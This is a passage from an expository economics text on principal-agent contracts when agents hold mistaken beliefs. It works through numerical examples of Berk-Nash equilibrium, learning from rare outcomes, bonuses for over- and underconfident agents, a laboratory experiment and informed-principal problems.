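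A misspecified belief can also be harmless. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker who pays a progressive income tax chooses how hard to work. One kind of worker wrongly thinks that the tax rises with income in a straight line, but experience teaches them the right slope around the income they actually earn. Their choice of effort depends only on that slope, so they still make the best choice. Another kind thinks that the tax rate on an extra pound of income is the same as the average rate on all of it. This understates the tax on the extra pound, so they work too hard.

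### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk-Nash equilibrium to describe where this kind of learning can come to rest. For a single agent, it is a set of frequencies with which the agent takes each action. The frequencies must meet two conditions:

- Every action the agent takes is the best one given its beliefs.
- The agent's beliefs give probability only to the possibilities that fit best, meaning those with the smallest average divergence from the truth, where each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it.

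Always taking B meets both conditions if the agent considers only 0.3 and 0.45 for A. The agent's two possible beliefs agree about B, so they fit B's results equally well, and B is the better choice under either. Sometimes taking A doesn't meet the conditions, because A's results would lead the agent to believe 0.45, and it would then prefer B.

Actions that the agent never takes have no weight in the average, so only the list it started with restricts its beliefs about them. The definition therefore also covers the greedy agent from the beginning of this section, which thinks A's rate is 0.8 or 0.2. That agent has two pure equilibria. In one, it always takes B and remains unsure about A, and in the other, it always takes A and knows that A's rate is 0.8.

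Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. If all the best-fitting beliefs also agree about every action, including untried ones, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, which for a single agent means taking the action that is best under the true outcome distributions.

### Does the agent settle down?

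An agent with misspecified beliefs may keep changing its mind. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a firm can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price, earning 68, and 2 units at the high price, earning 20. The firm believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but it considers only lines that fall too gently. After a long spell at the low price, the line that fits best matches average sales at that price but predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would earn 100. The firm therefore raises its price, and sells only 2 units on average. Enough of these results make it prefer the low price again, but further sales at the low price then lead it back to believing that the high price would earn more. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, the firm charges the high price one time in 36 and earns 48 less on average when it does than it would at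 the low price.

Esponda and Pouzo show that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They assume that the agent considers only the current round's payoff when it chooses an action, that it believes the world isn't changing, and that small random shocks affect its payoffs. The result doesn't establish whether behaviour will settle down.

Li and Oikonomou take up that question for an agent working under a contract. The principal fixes one contract for every round. The agent is greedy, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses from a finite list of possible beliefs. Their first theorem covers an agent with two actions and makes two further assumptions:

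- The possible beliefs are "generic". No two of them fit the results of an action equally well, and no three have divergences that lie on a straight line when plotted for the two actions.
- Under each possible belief, one action is strictly better than the other.

The share of rounds in which the agent takes each action then converges, with probability 1, to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, though the agent may keep switching between actions forever.

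Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to the agent that considers 0.3 and 0.45 for A, because both of its beliefs fit B equally well. If the two beliefs also differed slightly about B, the theorem's assumptions would hold, but the agent would still take B every time, since B is better under either belief.

The proof depends on the agent having only two actions. A single number, the share of rounds spent on the first action, then describes the agent's whole record. At almost every value of that share, one belief fits best and one action is best given that belief, so the share moves towards that action. The share can't cycle, because it moves along a line and its current value almost always determines its direction.

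With three actions, the share of rounds the agent spends on each action can fail to converge. Li and Oikonomou construct an agent with three possible beliefs, each exactly right about a different action and wrong about the other two. While the agent takes an action, every round divides the odds of one wrong belief by 4 and those of the other by 8, relative to the belief that is right about that action. Eventually this makes another action look best, and the agent switches. It cycles through the three actions in a fixed order forever, and eventually each spell lasts at least one and a half times as long as the one before. By the end of each spell, the current action accounts for about a third or more of all rounds so far. Its share then shrinks during the next two spells, so the shares keep rising and falling.

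Li and Oikonomou's second theorem shows that when there are many actions, it can be very hard for the principal to skip the learning process and calculate the equilibrium herself. The proof turns any two-player game into a contract problem in which one player's moves become the agent's actions and the other player's moves become its possible beliefs. An approximate Berk-Nash equilibrium of the contract problem then gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game. Computer scientists believe that the worst-case time needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium grows faster than any fixed power of the number of moves. If so, no simple learning rule can be sure of reaching an equilibrium quickly either.

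The theorem depends on an unproven conjecture about computation, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. It concerns the hardest cases as the number of actions grows, so it doesn't show that a problem with three or four actions is hard to solve. When there are only a few actions, the principal's more serious difficulty is that the agent may never reach the equilibrium she has calculated.

### Rare outcomes

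An agent that takes the right actions and considers the right possibilities can still learn too slowly if the outcomes that matter are rare. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is 0.9999^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is 29,956. An agent therefore needs about 30,000 trials without harm to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, which would take 82 years at one trial a day.

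As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is 3 divided by the probability in question:

| To put the probability of harm below | Clean trials needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

These figures assume that the risk is the same in every trial and that the agent notices every harm. They also assume that no harm occurs. If one harm occurs, the agent needs about 47,000 trials in all to put the probability below 1 in 10,000.

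The Kullback-Leibler divergence lets us compare this with learning about A. When A's true success rate is 0.8, each trial adds an average of 0.83 to the log odds favoring 0.8 over 0.2. When the true risk of a harm is 1 in 1,000, each trial adds an average of only 0.0014 to the log odds favoring that risk over 1 in 10,000. The agent therefore needs about 600 times as many trials to become equally certain about the harm, even though the two risks differ by a factor of ten.

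Meanwhile, the agent's own record can mislead it. Suppose many agents each take the earlier action, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire costing 1,000,000, a hundred times. About 90 per cent of them will see no fire. If they judge the risk by their own records, they will put it at zero and overvalue the action by 1,000. The other 10 per cent will see at least one fire and put the risk at 1 in 100 or more, at least ten times too high. These agents may then stop taking the action and learn nothing more about it, even if it is worth the risk. The rest will keep taking it until they see a fire.

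A sensible prior can make an agent careful before it has seen a fire. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk of fire is zero or 1 in 1,000. After a thousand jobs without a fire, it still gives the higher risk a probability of about 27 per cent, so it continues to count an expected loss of about 270 against each job. But its caution comes almost entirely from its prior, and an agent that started out almost sure there was no danger would be reckless for the same reason.

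### When is experience enough?

Experience corrects many ordinary mistakes. Suppose a driver wrongly thinks that a back road is slow, and roadworks on his usual route force him to take the back road for a week. He will discover his mistake because he gets the evidence without having to choose it, he is open to the possibility that the road is fast, and he learns something from every trip.

To learn from experience which action is best, the agent generally needs results from each action that might be best, or from something else that depends on the same facts. If A and B used the same equipment, for instance, a run of good results from B might be evidence about A. The agent also has to see the results and know which action produced them, and the outcome distributions must not change faster than it can learn them. The true distributions should be among the possibilities it considers, although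 it is enough if the belief that best fits the results ranks the right action first. The outcomes that determine which action is best must also be common enough to show up in the trials available.

The agent in the original two-action example meets all of these conditions except that it never tries A. If something made it take A ten times, it would prefer A afterwards as long as at least six trials succeeded, which happens about 97 per cent of the time. The agent would expect those ten trials to be worth 50 less than ten rounds of B, but their true expected value to the principal is 300 more.

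## How should rewards be set for a mistaken agent?

A principal can sometimes make up for an agent's false beliefs by paying more for good results, but she has to pay more the less the agent thinks its choice affects the result. So far, the agent in the two-action example has shared the principal's objective. Suppose now that it cares only about its pay and A's extra cost of 10, which it bears itself. The principal can't see which action it takes, so she pays a bonus *b* if the job succeeds and nothing if it fails.

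The agent knows that B succeeds with probability 0.4. If it puts A's chance of success at *p*, it expects to net *pb* − 10 from A and 0.4*b* from B. An indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so it takes A whenever

*b* ≥ 10/(*p* − 0.4)

Action A's true probability of success is 0.8, so the principal earns 0.8 × (100 − *b*) on average when the agent takes A. If she offers no bonus, the agent takes B and she earns 40.

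| Agent's estimate for A | Smallest bonus that makes it take A | What the principal then earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 64 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 60 |
| 0.70 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.45 | 200 | −80 |

If the agent puts A's chance of success at 0.6, the principal does no better by inducing A than by offering nothing and letting the agent take B. If the agent puts it at 0.45, the bonus would have to be twice what success is worth, so no affordable bonus works. The bonus motivates the agent only through the difference it sees between the two actions' chances of success. The true difference is 0.4, but an agent that puts A at 0.45 sees a difference of only 0.05, so it needs a bonus eight times as large as an agent with correct beliefs would.

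A bonus too small to change the agent's choice leaves the principal worse off than no bonus. If she offers 25 to the agent that puts A's chance of success at 0.45, it still takes B and collects the bonus 40 per cent of the time. She then expects 0.4 × 75 = 30, compared with 40 if she offered no bonus. She therefore needs some idea of what the agent believes. If she thinks its estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.6, a bonus of 25 earns her 60 in the first case and 30 in the second, an average of 45. This is more than the 40 she would get from a bonus of 50, which is large enough to make the agent choose A in both cases.

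These figures assume that the job is done once and that the agent infers nothing from the size of the bonus. In a repeated job, a bonus that loses money at first could still be worthwhile if it led the agent to try A and learn from the results.

### Overconfidence and exploitation

A principal can motivate an overconfident agent with a smaller bonus. If the agent puts A's chance of success at 0.9 when it is really 0.8, a bonus of 20 is enough, and the principal earns 64. The agent expects to net 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 from A, the same as the 0.4 × 20 = 8 it would get from B, but on average it nets only 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6. An agent with correct beliefs would have received a bonus of 25 and netted 10, so the mistake costs the agent 4, all of which goes to the principal.

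Whether this contract is exploitative depends on the agent's alternatives. Schumacher and Thysen call a contract exploitative if the agent's true expected payoff is less than it could have had by refusing. If the agent had no other offer, it is still 6 better off than if it had refused. If it turned down another job worth 7 to take the contract, it is 1 worse off, and it signed only because it expected 8.

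The harm can be much greater if the principal can charge a fee for the job, or equivalently cut a fixed wage. Suppose she charges everything the agent expects to net, which is *pb* − 10. Her total earnings are then

0.8 × (100 − *b*) + *pb* − 10 = 70 + (*p* − 0.8)*b*

For the agent that puts A at 0.9, the principal's expected profit is 70 + 0.1*b, so she gains from every increase in the bonus. With a bonus of 100 and a fee of 80, she has in effect sold the agent a job worth 70 for 80, and the agent loses 10 on average. If the bonus goes above 100, she earns more when the job fails than when it succeeds. De la Rosa (2007) points out in *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard* that she would then have a reason to sabotage the work, and considers such contracts unrealistic.

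The same formula shows that an agent who underestimates A can profit from its mistake. If the agent puts A's chance of success at 0.6, the principal can offer a bonus of 50 and charge a fee of 20. She then earns 60, which is more than she would earn if the agent chose B. The agent expects to break even, but on average it nets 0.8 × 50 − 10 − 20 = 10. With fees, the principal prefers A to B as long as the agent's estimate is above 0.5. An agent sharing her objective would switch to A at the same estimate, because the bonus needed there is 100, which gives the agent the full value of success. But many agents can't pay a fee, and many contracts don't allow one.

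Schumacher and Thysen question how long this exploitation can last once the agent gains experience. The overconfident agent takes A, so it sees A's results. If it considers the true figure of 0.8 possible, a hundred trials will typically multiply the odds in favour of 0.8 over 0.9 by about 85. The principal's advantage is therefore most likely to last in jobs that the agent does only a few times, such as founding a company, or when the agent has ruled out the true figure.

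### Incentives and bets

The agent above is risk-neutral, so nothing limits the size of the bet the principal would like to make with it. In de la Rosa's model, the agent is risk-averse, and the two parties know they disagree but don't change their minds. The job succeeds with probability *q* if the agent makes no effort and *q* + *v* if it makes an effort. The agent can be overconfident about the base probability *q*, the value of effort *v*, or both. In the two-action example, B is no effort, A is effort, and *q* and *v* are both 0.4.

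Overconfidence then has two opposed effects on the contract. If the agent overestimates *v*, a smaller reward for success is enough to make it work, which de la Rosa calls the incentive effect. But an agent that overestimates its overall chance of success also overvalues pay that depends on success, so the principal can hire it for less by promising more for success and less for failure. De la Rosa calls this the wager effect, and it makes pay depend more on results.

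Suppose the agent's utility from pay is the logarithm of its pay, so a given percentage rise always adds the same utility, and A's extra effort lowers its utility by 0.5. Let *r* be its pay after success divided by its pay after failure. The agent takes A if (*p* − 0.4) × ln *r* ≥ 0.5, which gives the smallest *r* that motivates it. Even if the principal didn't need to motivate the agent, she would bet with it on the outcome by setting *r* equal to its odds of success divided by hers. For example, if the agent gives A a 0.9 chance of success, its odds are 9 to 1 and hers are 4 to 1, so *r* would be 2.25. The best contract uses the larger of these two ratios.

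| Agent's estimate for A | Smallest ratio that makes it take A | Ratio from betting alone | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.49 | 1.00 | 3.49 |
| 0.85 | 3.04 | 1.42 | 3.04 |
| 0.90 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 2.72 |
| 0.95 | 2.48 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

As the agent becomes more confident, its pay at first depends less on success, because it needs less persuading to work. Somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, the bet on the two sides' differing beliefs starts to determine the contract, and the agent's pay then depends on success far more than is needed to make it work. De la Rosa proves that this pattern holds generally for risk-averse agents choosing between effort and no effort. He suggests that it could explain why small bonuses sometimes motivate ordinary employees while executives' pay depends heavily on results. In 1995, Continental Airlines paid each hourly employee 65 dollars for every month in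 which the airline ranked among the top five for punctuality, with surprisingly good results. Overconfidence about the value of effort is one possible explanation, but an earlier study of the scheme attributed the results to employees monitoring one another.

An agent that is optimistic about every action can still be hard to motivate. De la Rosa describes an agent that believes any project it joins is bound to succeed. If it gave A a 0.95 chance of success and B a 0.9 chance, the difference would be 0.05, the same as for the pessimistic agent in the two-action example. In the simple version without risk aversion, it would therefore need the same bonus of 200.

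Bargaining power determines who gains from the agent's confidence. When several principals with correct beliefs compete for one agent, they bid its expected pay up to everything the job is expected to bring in. An agent that slightly overestimates the value of its effort then gains, because it bears less risk for the same average pay. A single principal keeps the gain from this lower risk and also pays the agent less on average, so even slight overconfidence hurts the agent. If several applicants are equally able, she does best to hire the most overconfident one, provided that their confidence doesn't extend to their other job prospects.

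### When the principal is the more optimistic party

The principal in the two-action example thinks success is more likely than the agent does, so a pound promised for success costs her more in expectation than it is worth to the agent. She would rather bet on their disagreement by promising the pound for failure, but this would weaken the agent's reason to take A. With only two outcomes, she has to pay more for success than for failure if she wants A. With three or more, she can compromise between betting and motivating the agent, and the best pay scheme can look strange.

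Dumav and colleagues analyse contracts with any number of outcomes and any pair of beliefs. Suppose again that the agent values its pay by its logarithm, and that it can work hard or take it easy. For each outcome, let *h* and *l* be the probabilities that the agent gives it under hard and easy work, and let *k* be the principal's probability for it under hard work. Their condition for the cheapest contract that gets hard work then becomes

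pay = [λ*h* + μ(*h* − *l*)]/*k*

The constants λ and μ are just large enough to make the agent accept the job and work hard. The term with λ reflects the bet between the two parties, and the term with μ adds the incentive. If the bet alone gives the agent enough reason to work hard, μ is zero. This happens when the agent is sufficiently more optimistic than the principal, as in the last row of the table above.

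In the following example, the agent could earn a guaranteed 55 for easy work elsewhere, and it dislikes hard work about as much as losing 31 per cent of its pay. With these figures, λ is 100 and μ is 90.

| | Poor result | Fair result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's probability under easy work | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Agent's probability under hard work | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Principal's probability under hard work | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
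| Cheapest pay that gets hard work | 30 | 163 | 80 |
| Cheapest pay if she shared the agent's beliefs | 35 | 103 | 126 |

The agent earns twice as much for a fair result as for a good one. The principal expects a good result 60 per cent of the time and the agent only 30 per cent, so rewarding good results is expensive for her. They nearly agree on how likely a fair result is, and the agent also takes one as a sign of hard work, so she attaches most of the reward to fair results. If she could watch the agent and needed no incentive, its pay would fall as results improved, in the proportions 3 to 1.33 to 0.5.

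Dumav and colleagues prove that pay always rises with results if the agent is more optimistic than the principal, meaning that the ratio of the agent's probability for a result to the principal's is higher for better results. If the principal is more optimistic, pay can fall as results improve. *Optimal contracts when the players think differently* (2025) reports the same findings and warns that the second case breaks the link between pay and performance. A principal is in this second case when she correctly expects better results from an action than her agent does.

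Under a scheme like the one in the table, an agent about to produce a good result would earn more by spoiling it, if it can, and collecting the pay for a fair one. For this reason, de la Rosa considers schemes in which pay falls as results improve unrealistic. But if the principal rules them out, she has to pay more for hard work or do without it.

The best scheme also changes with the size of the disagreement. In a version with three outcomes and a particular form of risk aversion, Dumav and colleagues find that when the principal comes to think one outcome more likely and another less likely, she should pay less for the first and more for the second. She therefore has to know her own beliefs and the agent's quite precisely, and be able to explain a pay scheme the agent may find perverse.

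### An agent with a simplified picture of its job

The models above take the agent's false beliefs as given. Schumacher and Thysen instead derive them from what the agent sees in its work and its incomplete picture of cause and effect. Their example is the marketer who ignores the harm his cold calls do to the firm's reputation.

If the damage to the firm's reputation lowered customers' chances of buying by 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the marketer's other figures stayed the same, 62 per cent of customers would buy with calls. Without calls, 56 per cent would buy, but the marketer thinks only 46 per cent would. He therefore believes that calling adds 16 percentage points to sales, when it really adds 6.

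Suppose each sale is worth 100 to the firm, and calling takes effort that the marketer values at 0.8 per customer. The mistaken marketer will make the calls for a commission of 0.8/0.16 = 5 per sale, while one with correct beliefs would need 0.8/0.06, or about 13.3. The firm earns 0.62 × 95 = 58.9 per customer from the mistaken marketer. If it paid the well-informed marketer enough to call, it would earn only 53.7, so it would do better to let him stop calling and earn 56.

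The marketer nets 0.62 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.3 per customer, but he would have netted 0.56 × 5 = 2.8 without calling. Like the overconfident agent, he chooses the action that is worse for him. But he predicts his own earnings correctly, so he won't accept a job that truly pays less than his alternatives. Schumacher and Thysen show that this holds whenever the agent's picture is "perfect", meaning that if it includes two causes of the same thing, it also includes any link between them. The principal gains from the agent's mistake but, by their definition, does not exploit it.

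This kind of overconfidence is also more likely to last, because the agent's results match its predictions. Schumacher and Thysen suggest that such overconfidence depends on the agent's job as well as its character. For example, a technical expert who starts managing people whose work she doesn't fully understand may overestimate what they can achieve, and therefore what her own effort achieves through them. In the model, this makes her cheaper to motivate, although management writers usually treat it as a problem.

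### A laboratory test

Sautmann (2011), in *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs*, tested whether principals adjust pay to an agent's confidence. The 92 participants, mostly New York University students, took a ten-question trivia quiz and guessed their own scores. In each session, the quarter who overestimated their scores the most and the quarter who underestimated them the most became two separate groups of employees, and the rest became employers. The overconfident employees guessed 1.4 points too high on average, and the underconfident ones 2.3 points too low.

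In each of 30 paid rounds, an employer offered an employee one wage for a high result and another for a low result. If the employee refused, the employee got 100 points and the employer got nothing. An employee who accepted could spend 20 points to raise the chance of a high result by 30 percentage points in each of three draws. A gap of 23 points between the two wages was enough to make spending the points worthwhile, since 20/(3 × 0.3) is about 22.2.

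In half of the rounds, the employee's quiz score also affected the chance of a high result. Employers saw the true scores and the guesses for everyone in their group, but didn't know which employee they faced. In the other half, the computer replaced the quiz scores with random numbers that both employer and employee could see, so that nobody's confidence mattered. Sautmann measured how much each outcome changed between the two kinds of round, and compared this change between the two groups. The results below are from the first eight rounds of each kind.

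| Outcome | Effect for overconfident employees relative to underconfident ones, in points |
|---|---|
| Employer's expected profit | +23.7 |
| Employee's true expected profit | −19.3 |
| Expected wage offered | −20.6 |
| Gap between the wages for high and low results | +0.3 |

Employers paid overconfident employees less and made more money from them, as the theory predicts. But they didn't make the bets that the theory recommends. Overconfidence had close to zero effect on the gap between pay for high and low results, and employees' investment didn't change significantly. Sautmann estimated from employees' actual responses that the most profitable offer to the overconfident group was 90 for a high result and nothing for a low one. For the underconfident group, it was 18 for a high result and 50 for a low one. Only 2.7 per cent of all offers paid more for a low result than for a high one.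 Employers may have thought such offers unfair or expected employees to reject them. The most successful employers did widen the gap somewhat for overconfident employees.

The experiment tests only part of the theory. Investing raised the chance of success by the same 30 percentage points whatever the employee's score, so nobody had a false belief about the value of effort. The experiment therefore shows how employers respond to an agent that misjudges its overall chance of success, but not whether an agent that doubts the value of effort needs a larger bonus. It also compares overconfident employees only with underconfident ones, so it doesn't show how either group differs from people with accurate beliefs. With only five sessions, it provides limited evidence of how much results vary between sessions.

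The effects also faded, and over all rounds the difference in employers' expected profit was only 8.9 points, small enough to be due to chance. Sautmann attributes the fading to learning, because overconfident employees became choosier about the offers they accepted and underconfident ones less choosy. This supports Schumacher and Thysen's doubt that exploitation would last once agents gained experience.

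### Can a tiny error be expensive?

In the two-action example, a small error does little harm. An agent that puts A at 0.79 needs a bonus of about 25.6, which lowers the principal's earnings from 60 to about 59.5. But Li and Oikonomou prove that, however small the agent's error, there are cases in which the principal could earn at least 1.81 times as much from an agent with correct beliefs. They measure the error by Kullback-Leibler divergence and require a single belief of the agent's to be close to the truth for every action.

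The example has three possible results, worth 2, 1 and 0 to the principal. The agent can be careful, at a cost of 0.6, or careless, at no cost. The table shows one version of this example.

| | Worth 2 | Worth 1 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, true and believed | 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.139 |
| Careless work, true | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Careless work, believed | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.859 |

The agent's only mistake is to think that careless work has a one-in-a-thousand chance of the top result. It holds this belief with certainty, so experience won't change it.

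If the agent had correct beliefs, the principal could pay it 600 for the top result and nothing otherwise. Careful work would earn the agent 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 on average, which equals the cost of that work, and careless work would earn it nothing. The agent would work carefully, and the principal would keep 0.862 − 0.6 = 0.262 on average.

The mistaken agent expects 0.6 from this contract whether it is careful or not, so it is careless. To get careful work, the principal has to reward the result worth 1, which careless work also produces 14 per cent of the time. She must pay 0.6/(0.86 − 0.14), or about 0.83, each time that result occurs. This costs her about 0.717 on average and leaves her with 0.145, slightly more than the 0.14 she earns if she pays nothing and accepts careless work. An agent with correct beliefs would earn her 1.80 times that 0.145, and the ratio rises to 1.81 as the probability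 of the top result shrinks towards zero. Li and Oikonomou describe the example with a cost of careful work of at most 0.5, but their proof uses 0.6. The calculation works for both, but with a cost of 0.5 or less the ratio is at most about 1.78.

This small error matters because the payment is large. The agent's belief about careless work is off by only 0.001, but a payment of 600 turns this into an error of 0.6 in its expected pay. If the probability of the top result were ten times smaller, the payment would have to be ten times larger, so the error in expected pay would stay the same.

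This is a worst case, and it relies on a contract that few principals could offer. If the principal could pay no more than 10 for any result, she would earn about 0.147 from an agent with correct beliefs and 0.145 from the mistaken one, a difference of about 1 per cent. She loses very little if she offers 600 to an agent that turns out to be mistaken, because the agent is careless, the top result never occurs, and she earns 0.14 without paying anything. Almost all of her loss comes from the agent's error itself, so she would gain little here from knowing about the error unless she could also correct it.

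## Why can the principal not simply tell the agent?

Sometimes the principal can simply tell the agent. In the two-action example, they have the same objective, so she has no reason to mislead it. If A succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, A would be worth 10 and B 40, and she too would want the agent to take B. An agent that knows this can believe her when she says that A succeeds 80 per cent of the time. It then values A at 70 and takes it.

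The principal can persuade the agent to take A even if it thinks she is only somewhat more reliable than a coin toss. The agent takes A once it gives the higher success rate (0.8) a probability above 1/2, and it starts from 5/12. Suppose it thinks that she can correctly tell whether A's success rate is 0.8 or 0.2 with probability *r*. When she says that it is 0.8, the agent's odds that she is right become 5*r* to 7(1 − *r*), so it takes A if *r* is above 7/12.

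### Doubts about her motives

Suppose the agent suspects that the principal earns a commission whenever anyone uses A, and would call A good even if it were bad. If the agent gives this a probability of *m*, it expects her to call A good every time A is good, and a fraction *m* of the time when A is bad. After she calls A good, the agent's probability that A is good is 5/(5 + 7*m*). This is at least 1/2 as long as *m* is no more than 5/7, so the agent can think she is probably biased and still be right to follow her advice. If it is certain of the commission, *m* is 1, so its probability that A is good stays at 5/12 and it takes B.

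Records of earlier trials can convince an agent that doesn't trust the principal, provided it can check them. A single success is enough to make the agent take A. But if the agent knows that she picked this success from ten trials, it is very weak evidence. A bad A would also have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten trials, so the agent's probability that A is good rises only from 0.42 to 0.44. A full record of eight successes and two failures would make the agent almost certain that A is good.

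If the agent knows that the principal has the full record, her refusal to show it also suggests that the record is bad, because she would gladly show a good one.

### Knowledge she cannot explain, and beliefs the agent won't revise

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, point out that a principal may judge an agent's prospects better because she has done the task herself or watched many others attempt it. Such knowledge can be hard to put into words. A head gardener may know which of two plants will survive in a particular spot but be unable to explain how she knows.

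She can still recommend an action. If the agent shares her objective and believes she knows something it doesn't, her recommendation is enough. If it thinks she knows no more than it does, it will conclude that she has made a mistake. A recommendation also leaves out her reasons, so the agent can't tell whether the advice still applies when the soil or the weather changes.

Some agents won't be persuaded by reasons either. An agent that has ruled out A's true success rate will conclude that the principal is lying or mistaken, and even good records can't convince it of the true rate. The principal may do better to make A easier for the agent than to keep arguing.

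Other agents, like those in the models of de la Rosa and of Dumav and colleagues, know what the principal believes but treat it as mere opinion. Records can still convince such an agent if it hasn't ruled out the truth.

### What her offer reveals

An agent can also learn from the contract the principal offers. Suppose again that the agent cares only about its pay and A's extra cost of 10. If it learns nothing from her offer, it needs a bonus of 200 to take A. But suppose it asks why she is offering a bonus at all.

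If A is good, a bonus of 25 earns the principal 60, provided the agent takes A. If A is bad, the same bonus earns her only 0.2 × 75 = 15, and she would do better to offer nothing and earn 40 from B. Only a principal who knows A is good has a reason to offer 25. An agent that works this out will conclude that A is good and take A for a bonus of 25.

A suspicious agent might instead take any bonus as a sign that A is bad. It would then choose B, and the principal would stop offering bonuses. The suspicion is unreasonable, because a principal with a bad A could only lose by offering a bonus, but the situation is still stable.

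Economists call this the informed-principal problem. Myerson (1983) explains in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* that a principal who wants to hide what she knows has to make the same offer whatever she knows, but her knowledge may affect which offer she prefers.

The principal can also benefit from keeping information secret. *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* (Maskin and Tirole, 1990) studies private information that doesn't directly affect the agent's payoff, such as how much the principal values the finished job, and finds that she generally does better when the agent doesn't know it. But information about outcome distributions does directly affect the payoff of an agent paid by results. *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1992) analyses this case, in which the principal may have to give up some of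 her own payoff to be believed.

### Paying to be believed

*Contracts in informed-principal problems with moral hazard* (Bedard, 2016) gives the example of a law firm that knows how likely it is to win a case but can't see how hard its attorney works. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the firm. Working hard costs the attorney 10 and raises the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 in an easy case and from 0.2 to 0.5 in a hard one. He could earn 20 elsewhere.

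If the attorney knew which case he had, he would need a bonus of 10/0.4 = 25 for winning an easy case and 10/0.3 = 33.3 for winning a hard one. The firm would add just enough wage to match his outside offer. If only the firm knows, it would like him to think that every case is easy, because it would then earn 0.5 × 75 − 10 = 27.5 on a hard case by offering the easy-case terms, instead of 20. The attorney therefore can't trust an offer of those terms to mean that the case is easy.

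A firm with an easy case has to make an offer that it wouldn't make for a hard one. Raising the wage from 10 to 17.5 is enough, because a firm that offered the same terms for a hard case would earn only 20, no more than it would earn with the honest offer.

| | Easy case: wage + bonus | Firm earns | Hard case: wage + bonus | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney knows the case | 10 + 25 | 50 | 13.3 + 33.3 | 20 |
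| Separate offers reveal the case | 17.5 + 25 | 42.5 | 13.3 + 33.3 | 20 |
| Menu, if both cases are equally likely | 13.75 + 25 | 46.25 | 9.6 + 33.3 | 23.75 |

The last row shows Bedard's remedy. The firm offers a menu of two contracts and chooses the one that fits the case only after the attorney has accepted the menu. The attorney nets 23.75 from an easy case and 16.25 from a hard one. He would refuse the hard-case terms on their own, but he accepts the menu because he must decide before he knows which kind of case it is, and the menu nets him 20 on average. In a hard case, either contract would earn the firm 23.75, so it still has no reason to choose the easy-case terms.

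Bedard proves that, under certain conditions, a menu can beat every set of separate offers that reveals the case if and only if the hard-case contract pays more than the minimum wage after a loss. Otherwise the firm cannot cut that pay. A menu also protects the firm from an attorney who takes every offer as a sign of a hard case. He would accept only the hard-case terms, which would earn the firm 40 from an easy case. But he would accept a menu of the two contracts in the middle row whatever he believed, so the firm can always get 42.5. Maskin and Tirole similarly prove that, in a model without hidden actions, the principal does at least as well in every equilibrium as she could with the best menu that the agent would accept whatever it believed.

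Such menus are rare in practice. Bedard cites contracts that let a publisher drop a book if it returns the copyright to the author. The publisher may know better than the author how much promotion the book will get.

### When knowing more earns her less

With separate offers, the firm earns an average of 31.25 if the two cases are equally likely. If it hired the attorney before either of them knew which case applied, it could offer one contract, with a wage of 11.4 and a bonus of 28.6, and earn 35. The firm also earns an average of 35 with the menu. It therefore earns 3.75 less if it learns the case first and reveals it through separate offers.

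Results that are more informative about the agent's effort normally make that effort cheaper to motivate. *Informed principal, moral hazard, and the value of a more informative technology* (Chade and Silvers, 2002) shows that when only the principal knows how informative the results are, in some equilibria a principal with more informative results earns less than one with less informative results. She may also get a different action from the one she would choose if the agent knew what she knows. The agent can gain from her private information, like the attorney who gets 7.5 more than his outside offer when separate offers reveal an easy case.

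Silvers (2006), in *The Value of Information in an Agency Model with Moral Hazard*, concludes that such a principal would gain by making the outcome distributions common knowledge. If nobody knows them yet, as when a franchiser enters a new market, she does better by signing the contract before she learns them. Bedard (2013), in *Essays on Mechanism Design and the Informed Principal Problem*, shows that a principal can sometimes do better by not learning everything, even if the information is free and she can offer menus. A principal who already knows A's success rate can't forget it, but she may be able to publish the records it comes from.

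### When a bonus is bad news

A bonus offer makes the agent think better of A in the two-action example, but worse of the task in Bénabou and Tirole's model. In that model, the principal knows how unpleasant the task is, while the agent has only a first impression, which the principal can't see.

Suppose a task is equally likely to be pleasant, costing the agent 10, or unpleasant, costing it 50. Finishing it is worth 20 to the agent and 100 to the principal. The agent's first impression is favourable 90 per cent of the time if the task is pleasant and 30 per cent of the time if it is unpleasant. If the principal knows the task is pleasant, she expects the agent to do it without a bonus. If she knows it is unpleasant, she expects the agent to be reluctant, so she usually offers a bonus of 30 to cover the gap between the agent's cost and its gain. An agent that is offered 30 can infer that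 the task is unpleasant.

The principal can't offer the bonus every time the task is unpleasant. If she did, agents would conclude that any task without a bonus was pleasant, and she could get unpleasant tasks done without paying it. In equilibrium, she leaves the bonus out for about 5 per cent of unpleasant tasks, just enough to make agents with a bad first impression unsure whether to accept.

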